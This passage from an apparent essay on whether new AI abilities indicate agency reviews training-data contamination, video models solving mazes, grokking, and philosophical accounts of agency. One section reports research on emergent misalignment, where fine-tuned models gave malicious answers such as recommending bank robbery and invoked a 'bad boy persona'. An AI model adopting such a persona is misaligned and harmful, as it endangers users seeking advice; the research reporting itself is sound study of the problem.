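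The last row is harder to explain. The larger model kept 17.3 of its 24 points after the researchers had removed nearly all the foreign text they could detect. They suggest that their language detector missed some foreign text, and that a larger model may make better use of what remained. Languages that share an alphabet also share many words and names, so learning only English already helps a model with French. The scores for individual languages fit the second reason. French fell from 29.1 to 23.1, while Arabic fell from 8.5 to 0.6. Portuguese went from 24.3 to 24.6, so chance probably also affects these scores by a point or more.

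Writing a foreign language depended much more on foreign text in the training data than reading one did. When the larger model translated out of English with five examples in the prompt, removing that text cut its chrF score from 47.7 to 25.8 for the same four languages. For 11 languages with less training text, the score fell from 26.5 to 4.9. These results support another of Mitchell's objections, that an AI system can't speak well-formed languages it has never had access to.

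The experiments leave the question mostly open for Bengali itself. With five examples in the prompt, the 8-billion-parameter model scored only 5.8 BLEU from Bengali into English when trained on all the data, and 2.8 when trained without the translations. PaLM scored 35.4. Nobody has trained a model of PaLM's size without those 43,046 pairs. Removing translations did less harm to the larger of the two test models, so PaLM might have translated Bengali tolerably well without any pairs, by relating its separate Bengali and English texts.

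If so, Google was partly right, because PaLM would have done more than imitate examples of translation. The broadcast would still be wrong, because PaLM had learned from a large amount of Bengali. The training data explain PaLM's knowledge of Bengali and most of a small model's skill at translating. Understanding how a large model combines two languages requires examining the inside of the network.

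### A video generator that solves mazes

Veo 3, Google's 2025 video generator, is closer to the composing recognizer, because it works with pictures and nobody outside the company can search its training data. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind gave it an opening picture and a written instruction, such as to slide a red circle through a maze, and then examined the eight-second video it produced. They did no further training for any of the tasks.

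The researchers analysed 18,384 videos. They judged 744 of these themselves, from 62 varied tasks with 12 attempts each. The other 17,640 came from seven tasks that they measured more carefully, mostly for both Veo 3 and its predecessor, Veo 2. Veo 3 could outline the edges in a photograph and colour in separate objects, though specialized programs did both better. It removed a photograph's background in ten of 12 attempts but sorted numbered bubbles in only one of 12.

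On mazes five cells wide and five high, Veo 3 found a valid route at least once in ten attempts for 78% of the mazes, against 14% for Veo 2. Software checked every frame for moves through walls. Ten attempts are generous, however. If all the mazes were equally hard and a single attempt succeeded with probability p, then

share solved within ten attempts = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

Veo 3's share of 78% corresponds to a success rate of about 14% per attempt, and Veo 2's share of 14% corresponds to 1.5%. If some mazes were harder than others, the average success rate per attempt would be somewhat higher. Veo 3 was still much better than Veo 2, but a user who gave Veo 3 a single try would usually have seen it fail.

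Veo 3 is very unlikely to have copied its routes from training videos. The researchers generated the mazes at random, and a grid of 25 cells allows 557,568,000 mazes with exactly one route between any two cells. But the training videos could still have taught it how people solve mazes in general. Video models of this kind train by removing added noise from real videos. If a video shows someone tracing a path through a maze, the model must put the end of the path in the right place to restore a frame well. The web has many videos of puzzle games and many photo-editing tutorials.

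Wiedemer and colleagues write that Veo 3 was "neither trained nor adapted for" many of the tasks it solved, and that removing noise was the only one video models explicitly train for. Like Google's reply about Bengali, this is about the training objective. Their paper doesn't describe what the training videos showed, so it can't establish that Veo 3 solved mazes without having trained on any.

Some of the results hint at what the training data contained. When the researchers asked Veo 3 to colour in each object and turn the background green, it scored 0.74, compared with 0.66 for a white background. The score is the area shared by the model's region and the true one, divided by the total area the two cover. The researchers suggest that green may have worked better because so many videos use green screens. They did not test this, but someone could by trying other colours. If green screens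 are the cause, blue should also do well, since studios use blue screens too, but orange should not.

Veo 3 was also very sensitive to wording. In one task it had to complete a half-finished pattern of coloured squares so that the right side mirrored the left. The researchers tried ten instructions that all meant roughly the same thing. On 25 random patterns, the best instruction succeeded 68% of the time and the worst 4%. On familiar shapes, such as letters and hearts, success ranged from 8% to 48%. The best wording told the model to reflect the pattern instantly and leave the existing part alone, while the worst on the random patterns asked for a smooth, realistic animation of the pattern being completed.

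The researchers conclude that their scores are a lower limit on what Veo 3 can do, because a better prompt might always exist. That's reasonable, but the results also fit a less impressive explanation, that the model reproduces certain kinds of video and does well when the prompt happens to elicit a suitable one. Their advice on prompts fits both explanations. They found that Veo 3 tends to keep things moving, which sometimes spoils a finished answer, and that it often does better when an abstract task looks like a realistic scene.

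Veo 3's mistakes could be as regular as its successes. In one test, it had to work out how one object had changed and apply the same change to another. Guessing among the three possible answers would be right a third of the time, but Veo 3 did worse than that when the change was a reflection or a rotation. It usually did reflect or rotate the object, but along the wrong axis. Taking the most common answer from ten attempts made the results even worse, which random errors would not do. A consistent error like this probably comes from training, though the experiment can't show which videos produced it.

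### The language model that rewrites Veo's prompts

According to documentation that Wiedemer and colleagues cite, the system that solved these puzzles also includes a language model, which rewrites each prompt before Veo receives it. The researchers acknowledge that this model probably supplied some of the answers. Their example is a small Sudoku, which the combined system completed in two-thirds of attempts. If the rewriter solved the Sudoku, an investigator would have to search its training text as well as Veo's videos to find the source.

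To find out how much the rewriter contributed, the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model that can also read images, the opening pictures for three tasks: mazes, the mirrored patterns, and steering a robot to a blue area. Gemini could not reliably solve any of them alone, so they concluded that the video model was solving them.

This is a sensible control, but it covers only three of the tasks. It also tests whether a language model can solve the task alone, when the rewriter might only need to supply a hint. Gemini could solve mazes when the researchers typed them out as characters instead of showing a picture. It beat Veo 3 on the small ones and fell behind only on grids nine cells wide. The most direct test would be to run the same pictures with the rewriter switched off, or to publish the rewritten prompts so that others could look for answers in them.

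### What other tests of video models found

A month later, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?*, judged Veo 3 less favourably. They built a test set, MME-CoF, covering 12 kinds of reasoning, from counting and geometry to reading medical images. Five specialists chose the cases and wrote the prompts. The team generated six videos for each prompt and rated the results good, moderate or bad.

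Veo 3 did well on short, visually simple tasks, such as following a path with few branches or showing light reflecting plausibly. It failed on long routes with many turns, and in one grid task it kept drifting towards an eye-catching cell in the centre instead of following the steps in the prompt. In geometry problems it often drew a symmetrical or familiar pattern instead of the lines the prompt specified. In a cucumber-handling task, it generated a new cucumber. Guo and colleagues describe its attempts at rotation as "more pattern-driven rather than principle-driven" and conclude that such models are "not yet reliable" as reasoners on their own.

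One would expect these failures from a system that had learned from common kinds of video. But Guo and colleagues had no access to the training data either, and failure on a long maze does not prove that the model copied its answer to a short one, because people also make more mistakes on longer mazes.

The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiedemer and colleagues treat any success rate above zero as a sign that the model may have an ability, whereas Guo and colleagues ask whether anyone could depend on it. A model that succeeds on 14% of attempts will fail six times in a row about 40% of the time, so the same skill can look like a discovery in one study and a failure in the other. *Reasoning via Video* (2025) notes that earlier tests of video models mostly measured how good the videos looked, so some of these abilities may seem new only because nobody had tested for them.

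*Thinking with Video* (2025) tested Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, on square, hexagonal and circular mazes, with 50 samples of each. Sora 2 could solve square mazes, but it failed on every hexagonal and circular one. If its true success rate on either of those shapes had been 6%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of failing all 50. The idea of a maze is the same in each shape, so a system that had learned a general method should have solved at least a few. Square mazes are by far the most familiar kind, and Sora 2 may have trained on many more of them. But curved and slanted corridors may be harder to animate, and this test can't separate the two explanations.

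Results also differ widely between systems. *MMGR* (2025) reports overall maze scores for three video models: 39% to 52% for Veo 3, 2.5% to 10% for Sora 2, and at most 5% for Wan 2.2. An answer counted only if the model reached the goal, did not cross walls, and left the maze unchanged. GPT-4o's image generator reached the goal in most cases but got almost no credit because it usually redrew the maze to make a path. The gaps between the three video models would be surprising if training on ordinary video automatically produced a general ability to solve mazes. Outsiders can't tell whether the gaps come from the data, the size of the models, or a language model processing the prompts.

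### When the training data are secret

Most developers of large models do not let outsiders search their training data, and a developer's general assurance is a poor substitute for a search. A search contradicted even Pichai's statement about parallel sentences, which was specific and public. An investigator should ask a developer what it searched for, which tools it used, how often those tools miss known examples, and whether an outsider can run the same search.

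Permission to read a random sample of the training data is of very little use, because the search has to target the ability in question. Counts from Briakou and colleagues imply that PaLM's data had about 2.4 billion passages, of which 16,138, or about one in 150,000, contained Bengali translations. A reader would need to go through roughly 450,000 random passages to have a 95% chance of finding one.

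If the developer refuses, public collections of similar data can support an estimate. Across the 44 languages in PaLM's data, the number of passages in a language correlated closely with the number that contained translations (0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match). Bengali and French both had about one passage with translations for every 50 to 60 in the language alone. Someone who knows roughly how much Bengali was in another model's web training data can therefore make a rough guess at the number of translations. Briakou and colleagues also cite earlier work which found that popular collections for training "English-only" models contained a good deal of text in other languages, so a collection's label is weak evidence of what is missing from it.

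An investigator can also test the system's behaviour with new items written after training has finished, as with the random mazes. This rules out memorized answers, but not practice at the same kind of task. Another method is to compare a common version of the task with a rare one that is about equally difficult. For a system that composes music, the common version might be a melody in the usual 12 pitches per octave, and the rare one a melody in a 19-pitch scale with rules the investigator has just invented. If the system does well on the first and fails on the second, it probably learned from existing music. Success on both would be more impressive, though it could still come from learning general patterns in the data.

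The strongest method is to train one model with the suspected examples and another without them, but this takes a lot of computing power. The 1-billion-parameter models in the PaLM experiments each took three days on 128 of Google's specialized chips, and the 8-billion-parameter models took five days on 512. An outsider would probably have to use a much smaller model than the one in dispute. The PaLM experiments suggest that results from a smaller model would tend to exaggerate how much the larger one depended on the examples.

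For the composing recognizer, the search should cover sheet music, spectrograms, pictures of piano keyboards and screenshots of music software, along with any captions or sound files that came with the pictures. It should also cover earlier training, because developers often start from a network that somebody else has trained. A recognizer that its developers trained only on labelled photographs may contain parts that were first trained on video with a soundtrack. If nobody knows what those parts were trained on, the claim that the system had never encountered music is only a guess.

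## Find out what changed inside the network

If an ability really did jump, nobody helped, and the training data did not contain the answers, then something in the network must have changed. The fourth check is to find out what changed. Researchers have done this most thoroughly for small networks that learn arithmetic, because the jump is dramatic and they can examine every parameter.

### A network that learned to divide very late

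Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the phenomenon in *Grokking*. They trained small transformers, with about 400,000 parameters, to fill in the gaps in arithmetic tables. One table was for division modulo 97, in which the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again. There, 7 ÷ 3 is 67, because 3 × 67 = 201, which is two 97s plus 7.

The table has 9,312 entries. The researchers trained the network on half of them and tested it on the rest. The network received each number as an unrelated symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 8 comes after 7.

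Within 1,000 training steps, the network got nearly all its practice entries right. On the other half, it did little better than chance until about 100,000 steps, and it needed almost a million to get nearly everything right. *From Approximation to Emergence* defines the grokking delay as the time needed to get nearly everything right on the other half divided by the time needed on the practice entries. That ratio is about 1,000 here. Anyone who had stopped the run at 50,000 steps would have concluded that the network could only memorize.

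The delay depends on how much of the table the network trains on. For a table of ways to rearrange five objects, Power and colleagues found that when they used 25% to 30% of the entries, removing another 1% lengthened the typical delay by 40% to 50%. With much more data, the network usually learned the entries it trained on and the rest at about the same time. It never learned one complicated formula, x³ + xy² + y, even with 95% of the formula's table. So whoever chooses the size of the training set largely decides how sudden the learning will look.

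### How a small network adds modulo 113

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what one such network had learned. Its task was addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. After about 10,000 passes through that 30%, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to almost 100%.

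The network had learned to add by turning numbers into angles:

angle for a = 360° × k × a ÷ 113

The whole number k, called the frequency, sets how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind round the circle. With k = 14, and leaving out complete turns, 100 becomes 140.2° and 50 becomes 70.1°. These add up to 210.3°, which is also the angle for 37. Wrapping round needs no extra step, because a complete turn brings an angle back to where it started.

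The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle, so it combines them with the angle-addition formulas from school trigonometry. If x is the angle for the first number and y the angle for the second, then

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

It then compares the result with the angle z for each possible answer, using

cos(x + y − z) = cos(x + y) cos z + sin(x + y) sin z

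This score is 1 for the right answer and lower for the others, but with one frequency the difference can be tiny. At k = 14, an answer that is eight too high scores 0.998. The network uses five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds their scores. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer eight too high scores about 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network. They replaced 433 of the 512 units in its main calculating layer with simple formulas based on sines and cosines. Accuracy stayed the same, and the loss rose by only 3%. When they kept only the five frequencies in the output, the loss fell by 70%. When they removed the parts of the calculation that carry those frequencies to the output, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

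### What happened before the leap

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the method, they devised two measures to look for it in copies of the network saved earlier in training. The restricted loss is the network's error when only the five frequencies are left in its output, so it falls as the trigonometric method improves. The excluded loss is the network's error on the practice pairs when those frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network relies less on memorized answers.

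| Phase | Passes through the practice pairs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | The network learned the practice answers without using the five frequencies |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Restricted loss began to fall and excluded loss rose, while the error on new pairs stayed high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorized answers faded, and the error on new pairs suddenly dropped |

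The trigonometric method therefore developed gradually, over about 8,000 passes, before it had any visible effect on the test results. The results improved suddenly afterwards, when the memorized answers stopped interfering. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes those answers as noise that had badly hampered the general method.

The memorized answers faded because of weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. Parameters stay large only if they reduce the error enough to offset the shrinking. The trigonometric method needs smaller parameters than thousands of memorized answers do, so once it worked, weight decay pushed the network towards it. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks did not grok without weight decay or something similar. But Power and colleagues' division network grokked without it, so there must be more than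 one way to grok.

These measures explain the leap better than they predict it. Calculating them requires knowing the five frequencies, which the researchers found by examining the finished network. Even then, they could not say in advance when the leap would come. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* similarly argues that people often can't break harder tasks into simpler parts until somebody has solved them. An ability that has been forming for weeks may therefore still surprise its developer.

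### What later work has confirmed and revised

Several later papers support the main account. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) also describes modular addition as a contest between a memorizing mechanism and a general one. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains where the frequencies come from. At the start of training, each unit contains many frequencies at random strengths. These compete, and the winner depends on each one's initial strength and how well its timing matched across the inputs and the output. The frequencies a network ends up with therefore depend partly on chance.

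*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) suggests that the method appears even earlier than Nanda and colleagues thought. It examined a simpler kind of network, which adds with square waves instead of smooth ones. The researchers trained some of these networks on data with so many wrong answers that the networks never learned to add. They then took the wave timings from failed networks and built tidy versions around them. The tidy versions got 95.8% right, while the originals got 0.4%. Some of that success came from the researchers' design, but the timings came from the networks. The paper concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already there.

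Some networks can add without these trigonometric formulas. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes this of networks without attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that the network essentially turns multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. To multiply 2 by 6, one can write them as 3² and 3³ and add the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5. The network's method had seemed much messier for a while, with every frequency in use, but the paper argues that researchers had been looking at it with a tool suited to addition. So an ability can look inexplicable for years merely because people have chosen the wrong mathematics to describe it.

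Grokking also happens outside arithmetic. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced it on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression, the standard method for fitting a straight line to data. Hardly anyone would call a fitted line an agent, so a late, abrupt improvement can't by itself be a sign of agency.

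### Abilities that ordinary prompts do not bring out

A prompt can conceal a new ability in an image generator, much as memorized answers concealed the new method in the arithmetic networks. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024), Park, Okawa and colleagues trained small generators on pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles. They then asked for small blue circles, which had not appeared in training. To draw one, a generator has to separate colour from size and combine them in a new way.

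With ordinary prompts, some of the five training runs succeeded almost every time after about 8,000 steps, and others never did. The researchers then tried two other methods on copies of the generators saved during training. In one, they added the internal pattern for "blue" directly to the network's activity. In the other, they exaggerated the colour in the prompt, for instance by changing its red, green and blue values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7). With either method, all five runs could draw small blue circles after about 6,000 steps.

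The researchers supplied the blue themselves, but the same methods failed on copies from before that point, so something in the generator had changed. Park and colleagues also took the part that processes the prompt from a finished generator and put it into earlier copies. Copies from about the same point in training onward could then draw small blue circles. The generators seem to have first learned to combine colour and size, and only later, if at all, to connect the ordinary prompt to that ability.

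The gap was much larger with photographs of celebrities. When Park and colleagues asked for women wearing hats, a combination missing from the training data, ordinary prompts still didn't work after 2 million training steps, but changing the network's internal activity began to produce such pictures after about 500,000.

This is another reason to test older copies of the composing recognizer, because an ability that appears when somebody finds the right input may have been there for most of training.

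Park and colleagues distinguish their result from grokking, in which Nanda and colleagues found gradual internal progress. Park and colleagues found that the ability to combine concepts appeared suddenly even inside the network. An investigator therefore can't assume that gradual internal progress precedes every sudden new ability. Most of the evidence comes from very simple pictures, though, and the researchers say the result needs further testing on real data.

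### Insecure code and hostile answers

Grokking and hidden abilities each concern one kind of task, but training on one task can also change a model's behavior on others. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

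Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and found that code was not essential. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and got malicious answers with each field. For example, when a user needed money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

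Fine-tuning on correct code or good advice did not have this effect, so fine-tuning alone is not responsible. The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests, so the bad data must have done more than undo safety training.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in four models that anyone can download. They fine-tuned each model separately on medical, legal and security advice, once with sound answers and once with subtly harmful ones. They then asked eight open-ended questions, collected about 30 answers to each, and had another language model judge the answers. The table gives the range across the three fields.

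| Model | Malicious answers after sound advice | Malicious answers after harmful advice |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0% to 0.4% | 22.9% to 27.1% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 0% to 0.4% | 20.7% to 26.7% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0% to 0.4% | 16.7% to 27.5% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 0% | 25.4% to 35.0% |

Each test had about 240 answers, so 0.4% is one answer. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, although the researchers used only one random seed.

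This case looks much more like a change of aims than grokking does. The adding network got better at the task people had set, whereas here training on one task changed the answers to many others, mostly in the same direction. When a person who used to be helpful starts giving dangerous medical advice, praising crime and talking about ruling the world, we look for one new motive behind all of it. Some of the models' own text makes this reading more natural. Wang and colleagues also rewarded reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, for giving bad advice during training. In those steps the models sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona" or to AntiGPT.

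But most of the answers in Vetter and colleagues' tests were still not malicious, and the change was easy to undo. Wang and colleagues nearly eliminated the malicious answers with 35 short training steps on secure code. The same number of steps on good health advice left the rate of malicious answers at 0.5%. These results make a settled new purpose less likely, but they don't rule out a change of aims, because a person's aims can also be weak or reversible.

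### Features that were there before fine-tuning

To find the cause, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Theirs had 2.1 million. They picked out the 1,000 whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad data, and tested each by steering:

new activity = old activity + strength × direction of the feature

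The feature with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned versions reduced such answers. Because the original model had never trained on the insecure code, the pattern must have existed before the fine-tuning.

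Wang and colleagues think the model first learned to imitate many kinds of character from its training text, and that some of these characters are more likely than others to write flawed code. Strengthening the features for those characters therefore lowers the loss on flawed code, but it also makes everything else they might say more likely. If this is right, the spread from flawed code to crime comes from the ordinary training rule and a feature the two share.

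As with grokking, the internal change came before the visible one. When only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, the toxic persona feature was clearly more active, but the models gave no malicious answers in the tests. Malicious answers appeared when the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

Vetter and colleagues tested whether steering with almost any feature would produce malicious answers. In three of the models, they steered with features picked at random from those that had changed most. These produced malicious answers at most 0.2% of the time on average, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for features chosen for their meaning. In Gemma 3, steering with a single feature produced malicious answers 62% of the time, well above the rate from any fine-tuning. But only a fifth of the features chosen for their meaning worked at all.

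The researchers also searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make a model malicious, but fine-tuning on the same material did after a language model rewrote it as questions and answers. Villains in the training data may therefore explain where the features came from, but whether fine-tuning makes a model malicious also depends on the form of the examples.

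### Is it really a change of character?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, think the talk of evil personas is misleading. They argue that the spread is ordinary generalization, in which fine-tuning has the most effect on prompts similar to the training examples. They measured similarity inside the original model, before any fine-tuning:

distance = 1 − cosine similarity between a prompt's internal activity and the average for the training prompts

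In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment was uneven after fine-tuning, and that internal activity before fine-tuning could predict where it would appear. They measured distance using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns of activity point in the same direction. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, prompts at a greater distance got less malicious answers from the fine-tuned models. The average correlation was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ranking. It was only −0.07 for the original models, so the pattern came from the fine-tuning.

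The figure of −0.73 somewhat overstates the strength of the pattern. Li and colleagues averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 similar prompts, which smooths out much of the variation, and reported the best layer of each network. A language model also produced the scores, and its ratings correlated only moderately with a person's, at about 0.6. Still, the pattern appeared in every combination and across many layers.

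Their other experiments are harder to reconcile with a single evil character. When they rewrote harmful advice as code, or insecure code as advice, without changing its content, the rate of malicious answers fell by 52.5% on average. They compared the internal directions linked to misalignment in differently trained copies of the same model. The directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were very similar, with a similarity of 0.77, but those for bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated, with a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it more malicious.

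These results count against the idea that fine-tuning switches a model to a single, general villainous persona. They are less of a problem for Wang and colleagues' account, which involves several features and also found that insecure code had its own distinctive effects. Both accounts trace the spread to patterns the model had before fine-tuning. Neither requires that the model considered its situation and adopted a new aim.

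### Does a mechanism rule out agency?

Finding the mechanism behind a new ability wouldn't prove that the system lacks agency, because human abilities have mechanisms too. A composer writes a sonata intentionally even though her brain works by physical processes.

If we know the mechanism behind an ability, we don't need to suppose an agent to explain it. The angle formulas and weight decay account for what happened in the adding network. Without that analysis, somebody might have said that the network got tired of memorizing and decided to understand, but adding a decision would explain nothing further. So the argument from surprise fails here, as does any claim that the network passes the Lovelace test, though this doesn't show that the network lacks agency.

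Whether a mechanism is evidence for or against agency depends on what it does. Researchers have a nearly complete account of the adding network, and no part of it represents a result to bring about, compares ways of reaching it, or changes course after a failure. This is good evidence that the network has no goals, on any view that requires something like these functions. If an investigator found parts of another network that did these things, they would be a mechanism for pursuing goals. In a language model with billions of parameters, a few features linked to malicious answers are much too small a part to settle whether the model has goals.

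Explaining how a system can do something also does not explain why it did it. We could know how the recognizer turns pictures into pleasing notes without knowing why it was running overnight.

### Emergent capability and emergent intelligence

A goal might also be a useful description of a system at a different level from its mechanism. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell point out that engineers can predict the flow of water from its pressure and total mass without following each molecule. They treat everyday talk of beliefs and desires the same way, since it lets people predict one another fairly well while ignoring nearly all the details of the brain. On this view, a complete wiring diagram of someone's brain and a true statement about what they want can both describe the same person.

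In practice, this suggests asking whether describing a machine in terms of goals predicts its behaviour better, or more simply, than the alternatives. For the adding network it doesn't, because "adds modulo 113" already predicts every answer. For the fine-tuned language models, "has become evil" predicts some answers, but Li and colleagues' distance measure also predicts which prompts will produce those answers.

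Krakauer and colleagues distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence. A system has an emergent capability when it succeeds at a task because it has formed a new and simpler internal description of the problem. The adding network is a fairly clear example, since it replaced thousands of separate answers with a few angles. Krakauer and colleagues might hesitate to call its ability emergent, though, if training had in effect programmed the result.

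Emergent intelligence is more demanding because it requires using such simplified descriptions to solve a broad range of problems, with small changes for each. Physicists did this when they applied the inverse square law to gravity, electricity and sound. A calculator has many abilities but can't adapt one to produce another, so Krakauer and colleagues call it capable but not intelligent. In 2025 they judged that language models showed emergent capability at best, and that emergent intelligence was unproven.

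*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* argues, by contrast, that neural networks have truly emergent abilities, which belong to the whole system and can't be worked out from its individual units. It compares networks with the weather, where tiny differences at the start can have large effects later. The adding network is an exception, because researchers did work out its ability from its parts, though they had to train it first. Even if the paper is right about large networks, we can conclude little about agency from that, because storms are also complex and hard to predict, and they don't want anything.

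A recognizer that composed music would need to do more than produce a good tune to show emergent intelligence. It might, for instance, use what it had learned about symmetry in pictures to write a melody that works backwards as well as forwards, and then apply the same idea to rhythm. That would be a remarkable discovery about how it represents the world, but it wouldn't show that the recognizer had goals, because Krakauer and colleagues define intelligence by how a system solves problems, and a system can solve problems that people choose for it.

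## Test whether the system pursues goals

To test whether the recognizer composes in order to achieve something, an investigator has to decide what would count as pursuing a goal, then interfere with the system and see whether its behaviour changes as expected of a system with that goal. On some philosophical accounts of agency, the recognizer is not an agent regardless of the experimental results.

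### What the main accounts require

The traditional account of agency starts from intentional action. *Interrogating artificial agency* (Wong, 2025) explains that, for Elizabeth Anscombe, an action is intentional if the person who did it can say why from her own point of view, even if she did not rehearse the reason while acting. Donald Davidson added that the reason must also cause the action. According to *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026), Davidson thought a reason pairs a belief with a favourable attitude, such as a desire. For example, a woman acts intentionally if she lifts a piano's lid because she wants to play and believes that lifting it will let her.

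The recognizer can't say why it did anything, because it only outputs label scores, and nobody has found beliefs or desires in it. On this account it isn't an agent. Attaching a language model that could answer questions would be of limited help, because its explanation of last night's sonata might be something it produced only when somebody asked. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a game in which a person tells a language model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". If the software always picks the model's highest-scoring word until the person asks for the number, the model is in exactly the same state in every game up to then. If the software then picks at random among likely words, the answers can differ. The model therefore can't have settled on 7 in one game and 3 in another before the person asked.

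For Daniel Dennett, a system is an agent if we need the intentional stance to make sense of its behaviour, whether or not it explains itself. Taking this stance means predicting what a thing will do from what it believes and wants, rather than from physics or from what its designers built it to do. We take it towards a mouse when we predict that it will run because it has seen the cat. The design of the recognizer and its decoder already explains the music, so the system isn't an agent by this standard. That would change if assuming that it wants people to hear music led to correct predictions that we couldn't make from its design, for instance that it would find another speaker when the first one broke.

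Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders required an agent to have three features: interactivity (it and its surroundings affect each other), autonomy (it can work without direct outside control), and adaptability (it learns from past interactions). Wissuchek and Zschech credit trained classifiers with interactivity and a limited form of autonomy. A recognizer with fixed parameters lacks adaptability, but if its developers let it keep learning from new pictures, it might have all three features even though it only labels pictures. So it could count as an agent on this account without having any goals, and the music would make no difference.

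Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde set a much stricter standard in 2009. Their agent must mark itself off from its surroundings, without relying on an observer to draw the boundary, and actively regulate its exchanges with them. Its norms, or standards of success and failure, must come from what it needs to keep existing. A bacterium swimming towards sugar is a good candidate, because it will die if it keeps failing to find food. The recognizer isn't an agent on this account, because engineers decided where it begins and ends, and its continued existence doesn't depend on composing well.

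The wording of the last condition matters a lot. Wissuchek and Zschech describe it as behaviour guided by specific goals and judge that large language models meet it. Fourie reports that Barandiaran and Almendros applied the original conditions to such models and concluded they are not agents. Anyone who cites these conditions to support a claim of machine agency should say which version they mean.

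Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that each of these conditions, and therefore any measurement of agency, depends on a chosen frame of reference. They would not judge whether the recognizer is an agent until someone had specified a frame, for instance by saying which parts belong to the system. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. But a train's speed also depends on a frame of reference, and measurements of it can still be right or wrong. An investigator can deal with most of the difficulty by writing down the frame before the experiments begin.

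### Sceptics and defenders of machine agency

In *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, Rehak (2025) is sceptical that AI systems have agency because developers choose their purposes. For Rehak, agency requires an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, an alternative one could have chosen, a conscious decision and, in the end, responsibility. Even the variety in a chatbot's answers comes from random settings that developers put there, and when a system fails to serve its purpose, they modify it as they would any other tool. Rehak attributes surprising behaviour, such as the market crashes that high-frequency trading programs caused in 2012, to complex randomness or error.

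Rehak's argument is a good reply to anyone who infers agency from a surprising new ability. It is less convincing as a proof that machines can't have goals, because people also get many of their purposes from parents, teachers and employers. A purpose can become a person's own if she relies on it in later decisions, wherever it came from. Rehak also assumes that these systems have no internal representation of their situation, but researchers can investigate that for each system.

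Defenders of machine agency can point to agents that are very unlike an individual person. Wong cites Tyler Burge's view that even some single-celled organisms act, because the whole organism coordinates its behaviour. Social scientists explain what firms, courts and states do by treating them as agents with goals, and Fourie describes Christian List's argument that they could not make sense of it otherwise. If a firm can be an agent without a brain of its own, lacking a brain doesn't rule out agency in a machine.

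The philosopher Manuel Velasquez objected that a corporation's actions always originate in its members, and that only they have real intentions. A sceptic could say the same of an AI system and its developers. Even if List has shown that a machine could be an agent, someone would still have to show that a particular machine is one.

Wong recommends considering a system's internal structure and its behaviour together. People who look only at structure tend to favour systems built like themselves, while those who look only at behaviour attribute agency too freely. Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed in 1944 that people attribute it even to simple shapes moving on a screen. Wong adds that if we found no plausible internal basis for a machine's apparent agency, we would stop calling it an agent, however convincing its behaviour.

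### Change what its actions lead to

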